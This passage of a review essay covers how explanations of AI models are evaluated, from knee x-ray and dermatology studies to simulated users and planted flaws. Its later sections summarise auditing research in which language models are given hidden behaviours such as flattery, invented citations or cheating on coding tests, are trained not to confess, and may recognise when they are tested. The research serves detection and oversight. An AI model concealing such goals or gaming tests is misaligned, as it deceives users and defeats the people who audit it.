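The test recordings were also easier than normal work in one respect, because the team chose ones on which the experts largely agreed. They represented the six classes equally, whereas 60% of the recordings from a second hospital belonged to the catch-all class. So the 71% may not hold in an intensive care unit, although a large part of the improvement might. The professionals tested were also working outside their speciality, and in that respect were more like people learning to identify birds than expert birdwatchers.

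### Concepts for knees and skin

Koh and colleagues tested their concept bottleneck models on a medical task as well as on CUB from the start. The medical model graded the severity of arthritis in knee x-rays on a four-level scale, using data from 36,369 x-rays. It first predicted ten features, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint, which radiologists had assessed for each x-ray and used directly to assign the grade. The bird concepts, however, came from non-experts.

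The bottleneck made the model somewhat less accurate than an ordinary network on birds, but not on knees. For knees, the root mean square error was 0.418 grades with jointly trained concepts and 0.441 for the ordinary network. The concept model also needed far fewer training images to match the ordinary network. The results probably differ because the ten knee features largely determine the grade, whereas the 112 yes-or-no bird attributes leave out much of what distinguishes the 200 species. A researcher who had tested only birds would have overestimated the loss of accuracy from using concepts in this medical task.

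Dermatology also seems to suit the design. *DermoGPT* (2026) argues that the two are naturally aligned because dermatologists already organise their practice around a lesion's visible form. The concepts in *A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust* follow the ABCDE checklist for melanoma, which includes asymmetry and irregular borders. A doctor can re-examine an image when a listed concept seems inconsistent with the diagnosis.

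Even when a model uses the same terms as experts, it may not draw the same conclusions from them. *SkinCon* (2023) introduced a set of skin images labelled by medical experts, and a model that used 22 of its concepts performed at least as well as the original model without them. The model treated ulcers and black colouring as signs of cancer, which makes clinical sense. It treated scars as a sign that a lesion was harmless, which is often right. But skin cancer can return near the scar from an earlier removal, so a scar that makes the model less likely to predict cancer might make a dermatologist more suspicious.

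### Dermatologists with a concept model

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, gave a model with 22 SkinCon concepts to 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each person judged whether the growth in each of ten photographs was a malignant melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or a seborrhoeic keratosis (harmless). The screen showed the model's answer and a list of concepts with sliders. Moving a slider changed a concept's value and updated the answer. One group also saw heatmaps.

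The dermatologists were right 78% of the time, while the model was right on about 70% of these images. But they all had the concepts and sliders, and no comparison group worked unaided or saw only the model's answer, so the study cannot establish whether they would have done as well alone. The published rates imply that they were right about nine times in ten when the model was right and about half the time when it was wrong. The model may have misled them, or the images that were hard for the model may also have been hard for people.

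The seven participants who used the sliders were about as accurate (78.6% on average) as the five who did not (78.0%). The group with heatmaps scored 81.7% and the group without scored 75.0%, but this difference was not statistically significant. With only 12 participants and ten images each, the study could easily have missed a useful effect.

People's changes usually made the concepts more accurate but did not improve the model's diagnoses. Only 14 of the 93 changes altered its answer. Furby and colleagues conclude that the dermatologists and the model relied on different concepts. Another possible reason is that people were not always correcting mistakes. The researchers classed 45 of the 93 changes as adjustments, made when people were unsure about a concept or wanted to see how the answer would change.

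Furby and colleagues used agreement with the model as a measure of trust. Participants who did not move the sliders agreed with it on 82% of images, which the researchers interpret as too much trust in a model that was right on 70%. But a dermatologist who ignored the model could still often agree with it, because both recognised the same melanomas. Participants reported giving the model's predictions little weight.

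The researchers ran a second study with 104 people, mostly university staff and students, who played blackjack with advice from a concept model. This time, some groups saw no explanations. Adding concepts raised accuracy from 85% to 91% with an accurate model and from 78% to 81% with a less accurate one. The overall improvement was significant (p = 0.042 on a one-sided test). As with the dermatologists, the sliders did not significantly improve accuracy.

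The blackjack study cannot replace the missing comparison groups in dermatology, because people responded to the model differently in the two studies. Blackjack players agreed with the model more often when they used the sliders (87%, compared with 77%), but dermatologists agreed with it slightly less often when they did (78%, compared with 82%). Furby and colleagues suggest that the dermatologists used the model only as a second opinion, whereas less experienced players followed it when they were unsure. The dermatology task was also artificial, since participants had one photograph per case, no patient history and only two diagnoses to choose from.

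### Examples, learnability and the number of concepts

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested three assumptions behind concept explanations that could also fail in medicine. One concerns the choice of images. Some methods explain a trained network by running it on a separate set of labelled images and recording which concepts accompany each answer. When Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same scene-recognition network with two such sets, one produced "grandstand", "goal", "ice-rink" and "scoreboard" for a hockey arena, and the other produced "plaything" and "road".

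The researchers suspect that the two sets of images differ too much in content. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12% of the images in one set and 0.5% in the other. They recommend using examples that resemble the network's training data, but few labelled sets exist. A hospital might have to use images from another clinic, which has different cameras and patients. This is less of a problem for concept bottleneck models because their training images usually come with concept labels.

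Another assumption is that concepts are easier for a network to learn than the answer. If a network recognises a bedroom more easily than a bed, it probably did not infer "bedroom" from "bed". Ramaswamy and colleagues scored how well classifiers could pick out images of each concept and each class. On CUB, the median score was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species. These scores may exaggerate the gap because the concept classifiers were simple ones built on a general-purpose network. The gap still fits Saralajew and colleagues' finding that models infer hidden parts of a bird from visible ones.

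Rare medical signs may be especially hard to learn. The SkinCon dataset has 48 concepts, but Furby and colleagues kept only the 22 that appeared in at least 50 images. The model's explanations were therefore limited to concepts with enough images, even if a dermatologist needed the others.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also asked how many concepts people can handle. They had 125 Mechanical Turk workers check everyday scenes for a list of concepts and then predict the network's answer from four options. With eight concepts, the workers recognised 72% of those present and took a median of 17 seconds per image. With 32, they recognised 57% and took 46 seconds. They predicted correctly about 64% of the time regardless of the list's length, hardly better than the 60% for other participants, who used example images and took 12 seconds.

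From these results, the researchers recommend using no more than 32 concepts, far fewer than the 112 in the original bird model. The exact limit is based mainly on preferences, since 82% of participants chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts. Recognition had already fallen at 16 concepts. Bogani and colleagues cite this work as their reason for using only six. The study included no dermatologists, who might manage a longer list of terms they use every day or might have less time to read it.

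### What developers kept and what they rebuilt

| Medical task | Kept from the bird design | New content | Source of labels | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | Comparison of image parts with prototypes | Three types of edge | Radiologists, with detailed marks on 30 images | Accuracy and attention to the mass |
| EEGs | Comparison with prototypes | Whole recordings, some shared by two classes | Majority vote of experts and trained annotators | Clinicians' accuracy with and without the AI |
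| Knee x-rays | Concepts first, then the answer | Ten clinical features | Radiologists' assessments of each x-ray | Error in the arthritis grade |
| Skin photographs | Concepts first, then the answer | 22 dermatological terms | Medical experts | Dermatologists' accuracy with the model |

The architecture was the easiest part to transfer. Concepts and labels required specialists, whom researchers had not needed when using the bird dataset. The measure of success also had to change, and it is still incomplete because none of these studies measured whether patients received better care.

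Even so, birds can be seen as a useful first stage. Researchers learned to train prototypes on photographs anyone could download, and the mammography team then needed detailed marks on only 30 images to correct much of the network's attention. They could ask a radiologist to help with a specific fault rather than with a whole new design. Their change to the scoring could also improve other prototype networks, including those for birds.

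A more critical view is that working with birds led researchers to make assumptions that don't hold in doctors' work. Each bird photograph has one correct species, the evidence is usually visible, and one set of concepts can roughly describe every member of a species. But EEG patterns merge into one another, and two knees with the same grade of arthritis may have different features. High accuracy on CUB also gave researchers little reason to expect that a prototype network would rely on areas outside a breast mass.

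The use of bird images does not fully explain that last failure, because Hesse and colleagues later found that ProtoPNet often matched the wrong parts of synthetic birds too. Researchers could have found a similar weakness before moving to mammograms if they had tested more than accuracy. The medical studies therefore support using birds to develop and debug a network, provided that researchers test for the right faults. They give much less reason to expect that an explanation that helps people identify birds will also help a specialist.

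Results from other professional settings are mixed. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) report a benefit from an eye-tracking study, whereas explanations did not improve the fraud analysts' decisions. The tasks and experts differed, so both findings can be right. A more accurate diagnosis is also only a step towards better treatment. *From algorithm performance to clinical value in AI-assisted skin cancer diagnostics* cautions that explanations may increase confidence and help AI fit into clinical work without improving patient outcomes.

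## Proxies that keep a link to the real goal

Few teams can test every explanation on dermatologists or fraud analysts, so most methods will be tested on a proxy task first. Doshi-Velez and Kim left open which features of the real task a proxy must keep, and later researchers have tried several approaches. Some train a program to stand in for the user, and some plant a flaw for people to find. Others invent a purpose for an artificial task, or start from a safety goal and design a test for it.

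### Simulated users

A user study can usually test only a few explanation methods, and researchers often pick the best-known ones. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) propose screening the candidates with a simulation first.

The researcher first generates examples. Each one pairs the information a participant would see, such as a person's details and an explanation, with the correct answer to the question the participant is asked. The researcher then trains a machine learning model, the agent, to predict the answer from that information, and tests it on new examples. Repeating this for each explanation method shows which explanations contain information that a learner can use to answer the question.

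Chen, Johnson and colleagues tried three questions. The first was forward simulation. The second was whether a model's output would rise if one feature of a case increased. The third was whether a model's training data contained a particular error, which the researchers created by replacing the ages of 10% of high earners with the average age, 38.

The researchers took human results for the first question from an earlier study by Hase and Bansal. They recruited 80 Mechanical Turk workers for each of the other two questions, 20 for each kind of information. The workers practised on 15 examples with feedback and then answered 15 more without it. Besides LIME and SHAP, the table includes Anchors, which explains an output with an if-then rule, and GAM, a model that adds up a separate effect for each feature. The agent's figures are for the largest amount of data the researchers tried.

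| Question | Information | Agent correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| What will the model answer? | LIME | 100% | 82% |
| | Anchors | 94% | 76% |
| | No explanation | 89% | 71% |
| Would the output rise? | LIME | 100% | 69% |
| | SHAP | 65% | 41% |
| | GAM | 64% | 46% |
| | No explanation | 60% | 49% |
| Does the data contain the error? | SHAP | 100% | 67% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64% |
| | LIME | 76% | 48% |
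| | Predictions only | 67% | 41% |

On the second and third questions, the explanations that gave the agent a large advantage also helped people by a statistically significant amount. The ranking for forward simulation is less certain because the margins of error in the human results overlap.

LIME was the only useful explanation for the second question, and SHAP was the only useful one for the third. A team that compared the two methods on just one of these questions would have chosen the wrong method for users asking the other. Both questions concern the same kind of model and data, so even a small change in the user's goal can reverse the result.

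The simulation also helped the researchers design the human study. The agent detected the error only 63% of the time when it had SHAP explanations of a single record, 84% with ten records and 99.8% with 100. The researchers therefore gave the workers charts that summarised 1,000 records. If they had shown one record per question, people would probably have failed no matter how well they understood SHAP.

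People's scores were much lower than the agent's, and small differences between agents did not carry over to people. On the second question, the agent did slightly better with SHAP than with no explanation, but people did slightly worse. It is easy to misread a positive SHAP score as meaning that increasing the feature will increase the output. An agent can learn to discount a misleading number from enough labelled examples, but some of the workers may not have. Chen, Johnson and colleagues advise researchers to look only at significant differences and to use the simulation to prepare for a human study, never to replace one.

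The main weakness is that the agent cannot choose to ignore the explanation. It has no other opinions, does not get tired and never accepts an AI's answer to save effort. If the mental-effort account of the food experiments is right, a simulation would not reproduce the behaviour that separated the two kinds of explanation. Researchers can still use one to rule out explanations that lack the necessary information, which is also the purpose of Hullman and colleagues' calculations.

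The method also needs a correct answer for every training example. A researcher can train an agent to recognise a known error in the data, but not to notice a problem that nobody has defined.

### Planted flaws

People often want an explanation because they suspect a model has a fault, or want to find out before it harms anyone. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, cite a model for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. Such faults are hard to use in experiments because researchers seldom know all the faults in a model. If they plant one themselves, they know what a good explanation should reveal.

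Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to estimate bone age from x-rays of hands, grade arthritis in knees and recognise dog breeds. They added a signal to the training images of one class only, so that the network could use it as a shortcut. The signal was a hospital's text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They then measured how much each network depended on it:

score = P(f(x + c) = j | f(x) ≠ j)

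Here x is an image without the signal, c is the signal, f is the network's answer and j is the class that had the signal in training. The score is the probability that adding the signal switches the answer to j. The researchers counted a network as flawed if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if it was below 0.1 for every signal and class.

They compared heatmaps using a measure of visual similarity on which two random images score close to zero and anything above 0.75 is high. Guided backpropagation, one kind of heatmap, was the best at pointing to the tag on hand x-rays. When the network was flawed and the image had a tag, the heatmap's similarity to a perfect map of the tag was 0.81. But the similarity was still 0.61 when the network was normal and ignored the tag. On images without a tag, the maps for the flawed and normal networks had a similarity of 0.75, so an engineer who looked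 only at such images would have had little reason to suspect a flaw.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, which measures how strongly an answer depends on a concept that the user supplies. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied them as concepts, but it did not detect the blur. TCAV will not reveal a dependence on hospital tags to an engineer who never thinks to test for them.

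In one study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, examined a dog-breed classifier and rated how likely they were to recommend using it, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
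|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and the concepts tended to reject the flawed model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these methods can confirm a suspicion about a visible signal but are ineffective when the user does not know what to look for.

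The medians are slightly more encouraging. Without a warning, people who had heatmaps or concepts rated the flawed model one point below the normal one, while people who had no explanation rated the two the same. A rating of 3 might lead a careful engineer to run more tests, even though it is not a rejection. People who saw influential training images gave both models the same rating, so the images seem to have made them generally doubtful. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) builds on this kind of test and argues that some explanations may work for unknown signals.

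Two features of the design are worth copying. Participants in the unwarned group did not know there was a flaw, as in real use. The researchers also included normal models, so they could measure false alarms. Many bird experiments lack the first feature because their designers have already decided what counts as a mistake. The drawback of this design is that a pasted tag may be unlike the faults that models develop on their own.

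### Invented stakes

Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *EUCA*, gave bird identification a purpose by asking people to imagine using a bird recognition tool to prepare for an important biology exam. They interviewed 32 lay people around Vancouver, for about an hour each, to develop a toolkit for designing explanations for people without technical knowledge. In other scenarios, participants imagined selling a house, checking their risk of diabetes or deciding whether to buy a self-driving car.

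Storyboards then gave participants more specific reasons to want an explanation. For example, the exam might require a short statement on how to tell similar birds apart, or the tool might contradict what they already knew. For each reason, participants chose, ranked and combined cards that showed 12 kinds of information, including heatmaps, similar examples, written rules and the system's accuracy.

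People's opinions of a card depended on their goal. Some praised decision trees, which branch on one feature at a time, as useful for writing the statement that distinguishes two birds. Others found the same trees confusing when the goal was to learn the birds. One participant liked a card that highlighted the differences between two similar species because it would help them remember the features, but also feared that it "will make me remember the wrong thing". Jin and colleagues suggest showing such comparisons only on request, such as when a user wants to tell two species apart. A study that only asked people to name the bird would have given them no reason to make these distinctions.

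The story also resembled a real use. Most of the Merlin users Kim and colleagues interviewed the following year wanted to learn from explanations, though they were not studying for an exam.

But the participants in Vancouver did not have a real exam either, and they did not have to identify birds afterwards without the tool. The researchers had picked the features on the cards by hand instead of using the output of a working system. The study therefore measured preferences for ideal explanations in an imagined situation, not how well the explanations worked. Some participants recognised the limits of imagining the situation. One said that information about the self-driving car would not help and that they would need to sit in one.

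Researchers could make the stakes real at little cost by holding the exam. They could teach people two or more species with different explanations, test them a week later on new photographs without the AI, and pay a bonus for each correct answer. The bonus would still be a proxy for a birdwatcher's motives, but it would give participants a reason to find out whether an explanation was helping them.

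### Starting from a safety goal

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study the internal workings of language models, have had a similar argument about proxies. Much of it concerns sparse autoencoders, which are networks that find patterns of activity called features. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something a person can name.

Researchers often compare sparse autoencoders by reconstruction loss, which measures how much of a model's original activity is lost when the autoencoder rebuilds it from a few features. This measure is functionally grounded because it requires no tests with users. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about. Newer designs had lower reconstruction loss, but classifiers built on their features did not consistently beat simple alternatives under difficult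 conditions.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested sparse autoencoders on a task with a clearer purpose, detecting harmful intent in users' messages to a language model. They wanted a detector that would also work on messages unlike those it was trained on. The sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which multiply each number in the model's internal activity by a learned weight and add up the results. Partly because of this result, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

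In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data with known features. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. Like the synthetic birds, such data lets researchers check a method against a known answer, but it doesn't show how many features the method would recover from a real language model.

In late 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a move away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models and towards problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, with progress measured on proxy tasks. The team recommends trying simple methods first, such as asking the model or training a probe, and designing new ones only when those fail.

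*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) recommends using proxy tasks, whereas Buçinca and colleagues used the term in a warning. The two positions are compatible, because Nanda says the proxy should be objective and connect to a concrete safety goal. One of his examples is work by the AI company Anthropic on models that recognise when someone is testing them, which could make a safety test unreliable. The researchers used steering, which adds a chosen pattern to the model's internal activity while it writes, and this simple technique worked better than more complex ones.

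A proxy can stop being valid even when researchers have stated the goal it serves. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a broadly favourable review of the team's approach, points to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable as people optimise for it. A team might spend months improving its detector on one collection of harmful messages without catching more of the messages that people will write next year. Testing the detector on new messages and occasionally trying it in real use would reveal this.

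A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* raises a different objection, that nobody can predict how the most important discoveries will be used. Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world, so a rule that demands a practical goal might have excluded them. This is a good reason to fund some research without an immediate application, but researchers who already claim that a method will help with safety should still test that claim.

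The harmful-intent test also covers only one kind of safety work, detection. To train a linear probe, researchers need examples of what they are looking for. An auditor who wants to discover an unsuspected problem has none, so a method that fails at detection could still help with discovery.

### Looking for a hidden behaviour

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested discovery directly in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours in a language model, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They trained each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations or documents that described the behaviour. They also used two methods to train the model not to confess. The tougher method penalised confessions as well as rewarding discreet answers. This produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

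The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model, used the tool it was given, and made ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. Another AI system counted the audit as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tool.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool had a second AI system write many varied openings, which the model continued as plain text outside the usual chat format, and gave the agent all the results. The same technique brought no improvement when the agent had to write the openings itself.

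Tools that examined the model's internal activity were less successful overall. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on average but helped in some cases. On one version of a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the agent found the bias in one of 16 audits without them and in eight with them. But another tool for reading internal activity succeeded in 14 audits, and the best conversational tool succeeded in 15. Steering the model towards honesty reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%, because the model then often produced false confessions that misled the auditor.

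The most relevant finding for the design of proxies is that tools that did well on proxy tests did not always help the auditor, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. These tests, used while developing the tools, took fewer resources than a full audit and checked whether a tool's output contained useful evidence about the behaviour. The agent never used text continuation in two thirds of the audits where it was available. In other cases, it had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder's features pointed to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code.

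This resembles the difference between forward simulation and the decision task in the food experiments, because a test of what information is available cannot measure whether anyone will use it. But the auditor is itself a simulated user, and a human expert might use the tools better. Sheshadri and colleagues mention an earlier exercise by Marks and colleagues in which three of four human teams found a hidden objective, but the exercise used only one model.

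The audit also differs from real safety work because every model had a planted behaviour and the agent could make up to nine wrong guesses without penalty. A company that investigated nine false accusations for each real problem would waste a lot of time and might stop listening to its auditors. Adding normal models, as Adebayo and colleagues did, would show how often a tool leads to a false alarm.

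### Are planted flaws too easy to find?

If planted flaws leave traces that natural ones do not, a tool could do well in these tests by detecting those traces. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found strong evidence of such traces in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They examined 33 models trained on narrow material, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice.

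They gave each model 10,000 unrelated texts and compared its internal activity before and after the narrow training:

δ = average of (h_after − h_before)

Here h is the list of numbers representing the model's activity at one position in the text. Minder and colleagues calculated δ for each of the first five positions and translated it into words. For a model trained on baking, the words included "culinary", although the texts had nothing to do with food. Adding δ to the model's activity also made the model write text like its training material.

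An AI agent that had this information and could ask five questions identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models, while an agent without it identified 39%, even with 50 questions. When Minder and colleagues applied the method to models given the kind of broad training that turns a language model into a chat assistant, they found few traces or none. Tests on narrowly trained models would therefore greatly overstate how well a tool that reads these traces can find faults that arose in ordinary training.

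The traces are partly avoidable. When the researchers mixed the narrow material with an equal amount of ordinary text, the agents could no longer identify the subject reliably. But in some cases the model also learned the planted facts less well, so making a flaw harder to detect may also weaken it.

AuditBench gives another reason to plant flaws in more than one way. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of audits when the researchers had trained the models on documents. Its advantage largely disappeared for models that had learned from conversations and had the tougher training against confession, where no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Anyone who tested only the first group would have greatly overestimated the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues accept that even their harder models may be easier to audit than models whose faults emerge gradually.

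Planted flaws can also be harder to find than natural ones, because a model with a natural fault has not necessarily learned to conceal it, and a user may notice it in ordinary conversation. Planting can therefore make an audit easier or harder, depending partly on the tool. Missing a planted flaw under favourable conditions counts strongly against a method, more than finding it counts in the method's favour.

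Researchers could strengthen the positive evidence by also testing explanations on natural faults already discovered by other means. One candidate is the fault Saralajew and colleagues found in a concept model, which inferred features of a bird's body from its head. If a new kind of explanation revealed this fault to people who had not heard of it, that would be stronger evidence than another success with a pasted tag.

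### Six features to match

The table synthesizes the experiments on birds, food, fraud and language models, and no research group has tested it as a checklist. A researcher testing only whether a heatmap is faithful can ignore most of the six rows, but all six matter for a claim that an explanation improves decisions.

| Feature of the real task | What goes wrong if the proxy loses it |
|---|---|
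| The user's goal | The test may favour the wrong explanation. LIME helped people predict the effect of changing a feature but did little to help them find an error in the data. |
| Freedom to ignore the explanation | The test measures what people can learn when they have to study the explanation, not what they use when they can skip it. |
| The user's skill | The measured benefit could be too high or too low, because experts already know more but are also better at recognising bad reasons. |
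| Base rates | An explanation that makes people suspicious may look helpful in a test with many AI errors and reduce accuracy in real use. |
| The pattern of AI errors | People may catch conspicuous or planted errors and still miss the plausible ones that occur in practice. |
| The costs of errors | Accuracy may rise without much practical benefit, as it did when the fraud analysts saw the risk score. |
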